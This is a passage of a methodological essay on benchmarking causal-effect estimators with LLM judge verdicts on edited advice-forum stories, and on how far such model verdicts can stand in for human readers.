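Anger raises the blame rate by 10 percentage points on both topics, so the true ATE is 0.10. For each story, the researcher now picks one version at random, using the chances in the last column, and discards the verdict on the other. On average, this keeps the angry version of 120 family stories and 320 money stories. The judge blamed the author in 36 + 192 = 228 of those 440 stories, or 51.8%. It blamed the author in 96 + 40 = 136 of the 560 stories kept in their calm version, or 24.3%. The plain comparison gives 0.275, nearly three times the true effect,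 because most of the angry stories are about money, and the judge blames more often in money stories whichever version it reads. An analyst who knows the topics finds a difference of 0.10 within each, and weighting by each topic's share of the stories gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

To test a method for hidden confounding, the researcher deletes the topic column. No adjustment can then recover the true ATE of 0.10, so the best a method can do is return an interval that contains it. Because the researcher chose the confounding, its strength on the Γ scale is known. Overall, 44% of the stories are angry. Among the 320 stories that the judge would blame even if calm, 57.5% are angry, and the odds of being angry are 1.72 times the overall odds. No other group defined by a potential outcome differs more from the overall odds, so Γ = 1.72. With the weight limits set by that value, the marginal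 sensitivity model gives an interval for the ATE from 0.08 to 0.43, which contains 0.10.

The confounder has to predict the verdict, or the plain comparison will be right without adjustment. The researcher should measure it on the original post, because an edit can change features such as length. If the method also receives text, it should receive the original post, because the edited version would reveal the treatment.

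When the treatment is an attribute the author already has, such as gender, the researcher can instead keep the verdict on the version with the author's real gender and use the swapped version only for scoring. The confounding is then whatever exists on the forum, including any difference in how men and women behaved. This is more realistic, but the researcher can't make the confounding stronger or weaker to see when a method fails.

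### The same trick with randomised trials

Researchers have built test data this way from real experiments for over a decade. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, describe two versions of the procedure. The version used above needs data with every potential outcome. Their examples came from software, such as a database that ran the same query under different settings. Researchers can also rerun a judge model, since it is a program too.

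The other version starts from a randomised trial, where each person has only one outcome. The researcher draws a treatment for each person from the chosen probabilities and keeps only the people whose draw matches the treatment they received. If half of the participants were treated, this keeps about half of the sample, however strong the confounding. Gentzel and colleagues prove that the result is equivalent to a random sample of what the first procedure would have produced. Unlike a trial, paired verdicts also give an estimated effect for every story.

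Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, found a flaw in the trial version. Suppose the 1,000 stories came from a trial in which 30% were angry, and the researcher applies the same chances of 20% and 80%. The procedure keeps about 372 family stories and 152 money stories, so the share about family rises from 60% to 71%. This doesn't matter if anger has the same effect on both topics. But if the effect were 0.05 for family stories and 0.20 for money stories, the true average would be 0.11, while a perfect adjustment on the new sample would give 0.09, and the method would be scored down for an error caused by the sampling.

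Their remedy is to keep each unit with probability

P\*(T | C) / [M · P(T)],

where P\*(T | C) is the chosen chance of the unit's actual treatment given its covariate, P(T) is the share that received that treatment in the trial, and M is the largest value of the ratio P\*(T | C)/P(T). In the example, M = 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. The researcher keeps every angry money story, 25% of the angry family stories, 43% of the calm family stories and 11% of the calm money stories. That leaves 225 family stories and 150 money stories, which restores the 60:40 split, although only 375 stories remain.

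In a simulation with 30% of units treated, the older procedure had an average error of 0.222, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true effect in 1,000 runs. The corrected procedure had an average error of 0.009, and its intervals contained the true effect in 97% of runs. The two procedures did equally well when half the units were treated. Paired verdicts avoid the problem because every story stays in the data.

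Keith and colleagues also tested the methods with a confounder that was hidden but could be inferred from text. They used a trial in which an academic search engine swapped the order of two buttons on its pages about papers. They made the treatment depend on whether a paper was in physics or medicine, removed that label, and gave the methods only the title and abstract. A classifier could recover the field almost perfectly from this text, so adjustment was possible but difficult. The error averaged 21% of the true effect with no adjustment and 12% with exact adjustment for the field. Double machine learning, which first predicts the treatment and the outcome from the covariates, had an error of 13% with decision trees and 191% with linear models. An AITA benchmark could do the same by removing the topic label and supplying the original post.

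The 12% error under exact adjustment is sampling noise, and it limits how accurate we can expect any method to be. With 1,000 stories, as in the example, exact adjustment for topic would typically miss by 0.03 to 0.04 in a single sample. The researcher should therefore repeat the random selection many times and report the error of exact adjustment alongside the errors of the other methods. If exact adjustment often does worse than the plain comparison, the confounding is too weak or the sample too small for a fair test.

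### How many verdicts the truth needs

A judge model's answer to a changed story is a probability distribution over possible replies. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes how to learn this distribution, either by running the model enough times or by calculating the probabilities from the model's internals. The second method works for open models when the verdict is the first thing they write. If the model reasons first, its verdict depends on the reasoning it produces in that run, so the researcher has to run it repeatedly.

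Suppose the judge blames an author in 60% of runs on the angry version and 40% on the calm one. With k draws of each, the standard error of the estimated effect on that story is

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)/k] = √(0.48/k).

Ten draws per version give a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than the effect of 0.20 they are meant to measure. A hundred draws per version reduce it to 0.07. The average effect over 1,000 such stories has a standard error of only 0.007, even with ten draws per version.

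Noise in the truth also makes good and bad methods look more alike. If one method's predictions of story-level effects are typically off by 0.10 and another's by 0.15, their errors would appear to be about 0.24 and 0.27 when scored against truths from ten draws, and about 0.12 and 0.17 with a hundred draws. The better method still scores better on average in both cases, but with ten draws its advantage looks much smaller. The researcher can correct for this by estimating the noise variance for each version, p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1), where p̂ is the observed share of blame, and subtracting it from the squared error.

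The method should be trained on verdicts drawn separately from those used to calculate the truth. Otherwise, a method that memorises the random error in its training data will score too well on the same stories.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces noise but changes the effect being measured. A judge that always gave its most likely label would blame the writer of the angry version and clear the writer of the calm one, so the effect would be 1 instead of 0.20. If the blame rates were 95% and 75%, it would blame both writers, and the effect would be 0 instead of 0.20. Researchers can defend either setting, but they have to choose one before they collect the verdicts.

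### Scores

The usual score for the average effect is the absolute error, |estimated ATE − true ATE|, averaged over repeated selections from the same stories. Also reporting the average signed error helps distinguish a method that is always 0.05 too high from one that is too high and too low equally often.

For effects that vary between stories, most researchers use the squared error in the CATE or its square root, which the literature calls PEHE ("precision in estimating heterogeneous effects"):

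PEHE = √[(1/n) Σ (τ̂(xᵢ) − τ(xᵢ))²],

where τ(xᵢ) is the true effect for a story with covariates xᵢ and τ̂(xᵢ) is the method's estimate. Two trivial competitors belong in every table of results, one that predicts no effect for any story and one that predicts the same average effect for all of them. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) shows why. It ran 16 CATE methods on 43,200 confounded samples drawn from 12 datasets, and 62% of the estimates were worse than predicting zero. The example with family and money stories would be useless for this score, because the effect is the same on both topics and a constant prediction would be perfect.

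Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the truth, and width measures how informative they are. The two must be considered together, since an interval from 1 to 99 on the blame scale contains every verdict. Marmarelis and colleagues therefore fixed the coverage and compared the widths. Intervals for single verdicts also require the verdicts to be numerical scores. If the only verdicts are "at fault" and "not at fault", an interval can only contain one answer or both.

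Estimating coverage takes many repetitions. Even if a method's 95% intervals are exactly right, its observed coverage over 100 samples has a standard error of about two percentage points. Observed coverage of 92% would therefore be no cause for concern over 100 samples, but it would be over 1,000.

### What a hand-written formula favours

IHDP, the standard semi-synthetic benchmark, needs no repeated draws because a formula gives both expected outcomes exactly. Of its 747 infants, 139 received specialist childcare. Jennifer Hill, who built the benchmark in 2011, created the confounding by removing the treated children whose mothers were not white. In the popular version, the expected outcomes are

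μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β) without treatment and μ₁(x) = xβ − ω with it,

where x is the child's covariates, β is a set of randomly chosen weights, A is a fixed offset, and ω is a constant that makes the average effect on the treated children equal to 4.

On this benchmark, a neural network called TARNet had an average error of 0.88, while causal forest, a method built from decision trees, had 3.8. Curth, Svensson and colleagues traced the gap to the formula in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021). A forest predicts by averaging similar cases, so it does badly at the steep end of an exponential curve, where there are few cases and the outcomes change fast. TARNet learns one summary of the covariates and uses it to predict both outcomes, which suits a formula where xβ appears in both. Causal forest also estimates the effect directly, which helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes.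 Here the effect is no simpler, because it is a straight line minus an exponential curve.

Making the effect in IHDP linear reversed most of the rankings, and causal forest did best. The original rankings therefore reflected Hill's exponential more than the quality of the methods, so they are a poor guide for an engineer choosing one.

The way researchers average the results makes this worse. Across the 100 versions of IHDP, the spread of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.5, so a few extreme versions dominate the mean error. Curth and colleagues suggest normalising the error or comparing methods within each version. The same advice applies to verdicts from several judge models, since the treatment may change one model's verdicts far more than another's.

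Formulas are still useful because a researcher can change one term and leave the rest alone, for example to test how a method performs as effects become more varied. No judge model allows this. But there is evidence that formulas exaggerate the differences between methods. When Gentzel and colleagues ran seven methods on 37 datasets, the methods performed about equally well on data from trials, computer systems and simulators, but differed much more on data with formula-generated outcomes. This suggests that it would be normal for methods to perform about equally well on a judge model's verdicts. It doesn't show that the choice of method never matters, because the comparison covered only average effects and used simple confounding, based on one or two covariates.

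### LIBERTy: a model inside a causal graph

A researcher can also specify the causes and have a language model write the text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this to test explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept such as gender or work experience influences a model's prediction. The AITA problem is similar because its outcome is also a model's response to a text.

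Their predecessor was CEBaB, a 2022 collection of restaurant reviews in which people edited each review to change one concept, such as the quality of the food. According to Toker and colleagues, many popular explanation methods often did no better on CEBaB than a simple matching baseline. But its texts are short, it has only four concepts, and its reference effects depend on how the editors chose to make each change.

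LIBERTy replaces the editors with a set of equations, and has three datasets:

- **Workplace violence.** Interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse has experienced verbal or physical violence. There are 1,317 pairs of original and changed texts.
- **Disease detection.** Posts to a medical forum, from which a model predicts the disease. The disease causes the symptoms here, so the prediction runs from effect to cause. There are 932 pairs.
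- **CV screening.** Personal statements, from which a model rates the applicant. There are 998 pairs.

Each equation calculates a concept's value from its causes plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns the concepts into a text of about 300 words, using a writer's persona and a template based on real material or a set of interview questions. To make a counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, persona and template, change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

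The recalculation makes the effect different from that of a gender swap in an AITA story. In the nurse equations, gender influences which department a nurse works in, and both influence the risk of violence. When the researchers changed one nurse from male to female, the recalculation also moved her from psychiatry to intensive care. LIBERTy therefore measures the total effect of gender, which includes its influence through variables such as department, and not just the direct effect. A method designed to estimate one of these effects will look wrong when scored against the other.

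GPT-4o generated the texts at temperature 0. At a higher temperature, random word choice would be an unrecorded cause of the text, and the counterfactual text could tell a completely different story from the original. At temperature 0, the same concepts produce the same bland text, so the personas and templates add some variety. Commercial models can vary slightly even at this setting, so the counterfactuals are exact in principle but perhaps not in every case.

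The first score measures the error between the estimated and true effects. The second, order-faithfulness, checks whether a method ranks two changes correctly. Suppose changing a nurse's department raises the predicted probability of violence by 0.30 and changing her age raises it by 0.05. A method that gives these changes importance scores of 8 and 2 ranks them correctly, even though the scale of its scores is meaningless, while a method that estimates 0.10 and 0.12 ranks them incorrectly. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that a method gets right across all texts, pairs of changes and possible predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

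The table shows results for explaining single predictions. The first two columns of figures average over five models and all three datasets.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Order-faithfulness for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Matching, with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
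| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Matching finds a real example that resembles the text but has the other value of the concept. The best version used DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on the task that the five explained models performed. It scored 0.88 when the explained model was also a DeBERTa. Its advantage over ordinary matching almost disappeared for GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the task.

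The poor result for model-written counterfactuals is more surprising, because they had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that models could score well on CEBaB by editing as people do, whereas LIBERTy requires the true consequences of a change. That is plausible, but Gemini never saw the equations and had to guess that a female nurse would probably work in a different department, while the matching methods could draw on texts that the equations had produced. They also say they used the best of four prompts for Gemini, but in their own comparison, a prompt telling it to hold every other concept fixed scored slightly higher on order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). The difference is too small to change the ranking. The result is a reason to be cautious about using a language model to guess the effects of a change, but it doesn't count against editing a story and then asking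 the judge for its verdict.

Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts, probably because of its safety training. This holds for CV screening, where its sensitivity to race was 0.42, compared with 0.64 in the equations. In the nurse data, though, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, higher than the 0.48 in the equations.

An AITA version of this design could use equations to set the relationship, the broken promise and the narrator's anger, then have a model write the story. Every confounder would be recorded, which is impossible with real posts. However, the stories would be synthetic, and the text may not match the values the equations set. Human checkers found 94% of the intended concept values in LIBERTy's texts overall, but only 85% in the CV data.

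### Realistic data with the wrong effect

A generative model that produces the covariates, treatments and outcomes together can distort the treatment effect. *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data* trained GPT-2 on 5,740 records with a true ATE of 0.418 and used it to generate new ones. A classifier trained on the generated records predicted real outcomes nearly as well as one trained on the real records, but the estimated ATE in the generated data was 0.50 or 0.51, depending on the estimator.

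A model can predict blame accurately and still badly misestimate the effect of anger, because its predictions may depend mostly on covariates such as the story's topic.

The paper's hybrid design repairs this by generating only the covariates and using separate statistical models for the rest. Its estimates of 0.43 and 0.42 were closer to the truth than those from the real records (0.40 and 0.38). That must be partly luck, since the repaired data can't contain more information about the effect than the records they came from. With a different covariate generator, the same design's estimate was off by 0.065.

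This matters for judge models because a researcher may want to train a cheap model to imitate an expensive or retired one. The imitation would have to reproduce the difference between the judge's verdicts on paired stories, as well as agree closely with the verdicts themselves.

| Design | Source of the outcomes | Where the true effect is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | A formula | Exactly, for each person | The formula can favour a method |
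| Subsampled trial | Real people | For groups, with sampling error | No individual effects, and lost data |
| Paired verdicts | A judge model | For each story, within the noise of the draws | Editing errors and a single judge |
| LIBERTy | A model reading generated text | For each text | Invented causes and synthetic text |
| Hybrid tables | A model fitted to real data | By estimation on a very large sample | The fitted model can get the effect wrong |

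### What a ranking on one judge model proves

Suppose method A beats method B in 95 of 100 samples drawn from the same stories and verdicts. This is strong evidence that A is better at recovering this judge's response to this edit, under this prompt and this kind of confounding. To generalise to other judges, the researcher has to treat each judge, not each sample, as one observation. With five judges, A would have to win on all of them to reach p = 0.03 in a one-sided sign test. The test also assumes that the judges are independent, but models trained on much the same text are not.

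A ranking of methods can carry over to human verdicts even if the judge doesn't react as people do. Gentzel and colleagues make a similar point about trials, where the effect may differ from the effect elsewhere as long as the methods perform similarly in both places. If anger adds three points of blame for GPT-4 and ten for human readers, the same method could still be best for both. This is less likely if the judge's verdicts depend on the covariates in a much simpler way than people's do. A researcher can partly check whether the ranking carries over by running the same methods on subsampled trials and seeing whether the order holds.

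The choice of confounding also matters. In the family and money example, one known covariate determines the chance of treatment, whereas real people write angrily for far more complicated reasons. A ranking of methods deserves more trust if it holds across several covariates, confounding strengths and treatments. The benchmark's builder also picks the judge, prompt, edit and confounder, and could keep changing them until a favoured method wins. Fixing these choices in writing before running any method prevents this.

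### What to release before the model disappears

Ordinary researchers can no longer query gpt-4-0314 for the verdicts missing from the first benchmark. A benchmark can outlive its judge if the researchers collect every verdict under both treatments first and then release:

1. The exact model version, call dates and settings.
2. The full prompts for judging and rewriting.
3. Both versions of every story, where the rules on Reddit data allow it, with the covariates measured on the original. Otherwise, the post identifiers and the edits.
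4. Every raw reply, including refusals and failed calls. Averages alone would prevent others from estimating the noise or changing the cut-off.
5. The code and random seeds that selected one verdict per story, with the probabilities used.
6. The true effects with their standard errors, and the scoring code.

With these files, anyone can use the existing verdicts to create new observational datasets that have different confounders or stronger confounding, without querying the judges again. Testing a new treatment or a new prompt wording does require new queries, so it helps to include at least one open-weight judge, whose weights researchers can archive and run again.

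Publishing both verdicts also lets developers tune their methods to the answers. The researchers could ask a third party to withhold the paired verdicts for a few hundred stories and score submissions on them. They would have to set those stories aside at the start, because they can't collect new verdicts once the judge no longer exists.

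## Drawing conclusions about people

Suppose a judge model blames narrators more when an edit makes them sound angry. The model's agreement with human readers on the unaltered stories doesn't show that those readers would react to the edit in the same way.

### A prompt with two right answers

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) argue that many simulated experiments use an ambiguous prompting strategy, one that turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. For example, a prompt describing a shopper who sees a product priced at $6 could be about what the shopper would do if somebody set the price at $6, P(Y | do(T)), or about what shoppers do when the price happens to be $6, P(Y | T). In the second case the price is a clue to other things, such as competitors' prices, since a shop that charges more for one brand probably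 charges more for its competitors too. No model, however advanced, can answer both questions correctly with one reply. Because models learn mostly from observational text, they may well answer the second.

Human participants have their incomes and habits before an experiment begins, so randomly choosing who sees the higher price makes these about the same in both groups. The prompt creates a simulated shopper, so changing the price in it may also change the shopper and the shop that the model simulates.

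To test this, Gui and Toubia took 40 supermarket products and varied each price from zero to double the normal price, in 11 steps. They first had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, fill in details the prompt left open. As the current price rose, so did the model's figures for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. They then asked the model whether the shopper would buy, 50 times for each product and price, and put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as prices rose. The model's demand curve was an inverted U, so over part of the range a higher price made its shoppers more likely to buy. The curve kept this shape when they excluded the price of zero.

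An analyst with observational data would adjust for the missing covariates. In a simulation, that means adding them to the prompt, which can make the results worse. Describing the shoppers' demographics improved the curve but did not fix it. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competing product's price, the simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about other things. Participants in a human study never see the covariates that an analyst adjusts for afterwards, but anything in a prompt becomes part of what the simulated person considers. Psychologists use the term focalism for giving too much weight to whatever has been mentioned. When Gui and Toubia expanded each person's description from 14 variables to 30, adding measures such as financial literacy and personality, the error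 first fell and then rose.

Their remedy is to disclose the design by adding to the prompt that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that each customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the mean absolute error in the predicted probability of buying from 0.532 to 0.397. Every GPT model they tested improved, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on people's answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error was 0.134 when all the prompts omitted the design and 0.113 when all of them included it.

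The argument about ambiguity is convincing, but the experiment supports the remedy less than it seems to. A program that always answered 50% could never be wrong by more than 0.5, so it would do better than the model did with its original error of 0.532. It would probably beat the improved error of 0.397 too, because it would miss by that much only if typical purchase rates were near 10% or 90%. Fine-tuning on human answers helped far more than disclosure did. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may explain some of the gain.

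### The same ambiguity in a moral story

In an invented example, a post's author spent a weekend away with friends and left a newborn baby with the other parent. The post doesn't mention who usually gets up at night. When a researcher changes the author from a man to a woman, the model's blame score falls from 70 to 50. The drop may reflect a double standard. It may also reflect an assumption that a mother who goes away, unlike a father, has been doing most of the night feeds and needs a rest. A model could learn such assumptions from the forum's posts, since much of the gap in blame between men and women there comes from the stories they tell.

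The analogy with prices is imperfect here because human readers also fill in what a post leaves out. If they make the same assumption about the night feeds, the model's guess helps it predict their verdicts. The guess becomes an error if readers assume something different, or if the researcher presents the 20 points as the effect of gender with conduct held fixed. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are estimating the effect of gender including everything readers infer from it, or the effect that would remain if the post stated all the relevant facts.

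The prompt would follow Gui and Toubia by stating that a coin toss decided the author's gender, that nothing else in the post changed and that each reader saw only one version. It would end with a question about the average score readers would give. Adding that the author did half the night feeds would remove the need to guess about that, but it would also make night feeds central to the judgment.

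Disclosure may have a drawback here that it doesn't have with groceries. A model trained not to discriminate may recognise a test for gender bias and give both versions the same score, regardless of how human readers would score them. A small pilot with human readers could show whether disclosure makes the predictions better or worse. The whole problem is probably milder for a 400-word post than for a two-sentence shopping scene, because the post leaves fewer details to guess.

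### Do verdicts move together?

The most direct test is to change a story and see whether people's and models' ratings change by the same amount. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* did this with 30 of the scenarios that had produced the 0.95 correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. The researchers changed a few words in each scenario, sometimes a single letter, greatly changing its meaning. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets ten times. The table shows average ratings before and after four of the changes.

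| Change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's *answer sheet* → *notes* | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

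Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from psychological experiments, changed by 1.25, only slightly more than the model it was built on. GPT-4o mini reacted least to the changes despite its correlation of 0.99 with people on the original scenarios, so testing only those scenarios would not have revealed the problem.

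The paper's conclusion that language models generalise by similarity of wording instead of meaning is too broad to draw from 30 edits designed to keep the wording and change the meaning. Some of the edits also produced odd scenarios, such as a man who stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. The instructions did state that surprising words were not mistakes, so the models had no good reason to read "shave" as a typing error. But the four models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably notice that "rightfully" reverses the sense. The experiment should be repeated with current judge models, and its design needs few enough resources for any study to copy.

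Models can also react to changes that don't affect people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In a second, preregistered study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no", whereas people didn't. Comparing two opposite wordings of the same question would therefore show a framing effect in these models that doesn't exist in people.

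Both studies also found that the models have a stronger omission bias than people do, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing over acting. Balanced yes/no questions don't remove this bias, because rewording a question doesn't change which option is inaction. A researcher who used these models to study how people judge acts and omissions would find an effect that exists in people but overestimate its size.

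*MoCa* (Nie et al., 2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled the features that the original researchers had varied, such as whether someone broke a norm or whether the harm was avoidable. It then estimated how much each feature influenced the judgments of people and models. The newer models it tested agreed with people more often overall but still weighed the features differently than people did. Those models are now obsolete, but the method suits AITA posts well because it shows which features a model overweights and which it misses.

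### Predicting the results of experiments

The most favourable evidence comes from survey experiments. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different respondents under each condition, and took the difference between the conditions' average answers as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85, which equalled or surpassed the accuracy of human forecasters.

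The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not appeared when the model's training data ended, so memory of published results can't explain the accurate predictions. On 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasters. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) covers an experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, a subject closer to AITA. Predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 experts, but only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

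GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In the 70 experiments, its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley. Halving every prediction would correct the average there, but not in every setting. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used GPT-4o mini to predict how often people would click on different versions of news headlines. The predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect, and halving them would have left about 20%. The reworded moral scenarios also produced too small a reaction. So a researcher can't know whether a judge model exaggerates or understates the effect of an edit without first collecting human verdicts.

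Small effects are the hardest to predict. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, which shows that GPT-4 could tell strong treatments from weak ones. That gives little assurance about its predictions of small effects like that of the poster's gender, which Sharma and colleagues put at roughly one point of blame in their four judge models. The matched posts of Betti and colleagues can't be used to check that figure, because their estimate for human readers is compatible with anything from a moderate bias against women to a large one against men.

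Models also often show significant effects where human studies did not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Cui and colleagues of models with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Some of those may be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. Still, if one model had both rates, a significant result from it would provide almost no information about whether people show the effect. Models produce so many significant results partly because their answers usually vary less than people's and researchers can collect thousands of them, which makes even a trivial quirk statistically significant.

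Simulations that predict individuals' answers well can still get average effects wrong. Gui and Toubia report that simulations of particular people, based on those people's earlier answers, predicted individual responses well across 11 behavioural experiments but replicated only about half of the average effects. In a Pew Research Center study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look almost universal. If a judge model answers as a 70-year-old man and then as a 20-year-old woman, its verdicts may therefore differ much more than those of real readers in those groups.

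### Can models stand in for participants?

Simulated respondents have advantages besides low cost. They don't tire of long questionnaires, and they could answer for groups that researchers struggle to recruit. GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments that were not in its training data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million human responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies outside the training set. Models can also supplement human forecasters. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

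*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* opposes using models as participants at all. It argues that researchers run studies because they don't know the results, and that models are least reliable on material that differs from their training data. It also cites a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as people do to every possible input, so some inputs must produce wrong answers. A model can still be useful without being right about every input. But researchers have no specification of which inputs a language model can handle, so they can't tell whether a new edit is one of them.

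The paper takes a more practical objection from Harding and colleagues, that researchers would have to check the simulation against human data and could then use that data instead.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory work, where a model helps decide what to test, from confirmatory work, which tests a stated hypothesis. In exploratory work, someone with 20 possible edits to a story could have a model rank them and then try the best three on people. If the model is wrong, the researcher wastes some effort or misses an effect, but publishes nothing false about people. Confirmatory work needs a guarantee that the estimate isn't systematically off, which past agreement between models and people can't provide. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, also asks for more than agreement in a single test, and says a model should reproduce people's distribution of answers or the effects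 of experiments, and that the match should hold when the prompt's format, the task and the population change.

The best results come from short, text-based survey experiments on Americans, and they concern which treatments work better. They justify using a judge model to choose edits worth testing, but not publishing the 15-point effect of anger measured on that model as an estimate for human readers.

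### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Researchers can partly answer Harding and colleagues' objection by combining human data with the model's. The human sample removes the bias, and the model's many verdicts can make the estimate more precise. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. Broska, Howes and van Loon apply it to studies with human and simulated participants, and call the result a mixed subjects design.

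Suppose a judge model gives verdicts on both versions of N stories, and on a separate random sample of n stories from the same collection both people and the model judge both versions. Let M_N and M_n be the model's average effects in the two samples, and H_n the average effect among people. The corrected estimate is

τ̂ = M_N + (H_n − M_n).

The bracket measures the model's error where people's answers are available. M_N and M_n are equal on average because both samples come from the same collection, so they cancel and leave the human effect. This holds even if the model is very inaccurate.

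Here is an invented example, with effects measured as changes in the share of authors blamed. Anger raises blame by 0.15 in the model's verdicts on 10,000 stories. On the 400 stories that people also judged, it raises blame by 0.14 for the model and 0.06 for people. The corrected estimate is

0.15 + (0.06 − 0.14) = 0.07.

Across stories, let the standard deviation of the effect be 0.5 for the model and 0.6 for people, and let the difference between the human and model effects have a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% margin of error is then

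1.96 × √(0.5²/10,000 + 0.4²/400) = 0.04.

People's verdicts alone would give an estimate of 0.06 with a margin of 1.96 × 0.6/√400 = 0.06, so the interval would run from almost exactly zero to 0.12. The corrected interval is narrower, from 0.03 to 0.11. Matching that precision without the model would require people's verdicts on about 850 stories instead of 400. The uncorrected model gives 0.15 ± 0.01, a much narrower interval that excludes the corrected estimate.

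The gain depends on how well the model predicts which stories have larger effects among people. The standard deviations above imply a correlation of 0.75 between the human and model effects on individual stories, since 0.4² = 0.6² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5. If the correlation were 0.3, the corrected margin would be ±0.065, slightly worse than the ±0.059 from people alone. The usual protection is to give the model's contribution a weight λ:

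τ̂ = H_n + λ(M_N − M_n).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves the model out. When the correlation is 0.3, a λ of about 0.35 minimises the variance and gives a margin of ±0.056, so using the model makes the estimate only slightly more precise.

A correlation of 0.75 is optimistic for moral verdicts. In the dilemmas of Russo and colleagues, the share of commenters who sided with the majority was spread evenly from 50% to 100%, so two random readers of the same text would disagree a third of the time. If one person judges each version of a story, this disagreement alone gives the differences between versions a standard deviation of 0.58, and no model can predict it. Suppose the true effect also varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that predicted every true effect perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.33 with the observed differences,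 and would narrow the interval by about 5%. Having more readers judge each version raises the correlation but costs more. Hullman and colleagues also warn that gains may be modest when human behaviour varies a lot.

The model may be more useful if people judge each story in only one version. The human judgments being compared then come from different stories, some far more blameworthy than others, and a model that predicts those differences can remove much of the noise they cause. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies such predictions as extra measurements in randomised experiments. It shows when each of several correction methods improves precision, and provides software that also divides the budget between human data and predictions.

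For the unweighted formula, the best division is easy to calculate. If σ_d is the standard deviation of the human–model difference, σ_M that of the model's effect, and c_H and c_M are the costs of judging one story in both versions, the ratio that gives the smallest margin is

N/n = (σ_M/σ_d) × √(c_H/c_M).

If people's verdicts cost $4 per story and the model's cost $0.02, the ratio of model-judged to human-judged stories in the example is 1.25 × √200, or about 18. With 400 human-judged stories, the researcher should have the model judge roughly 7,000, after which extra money is better spent on human verdicts.

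### What the correction requires

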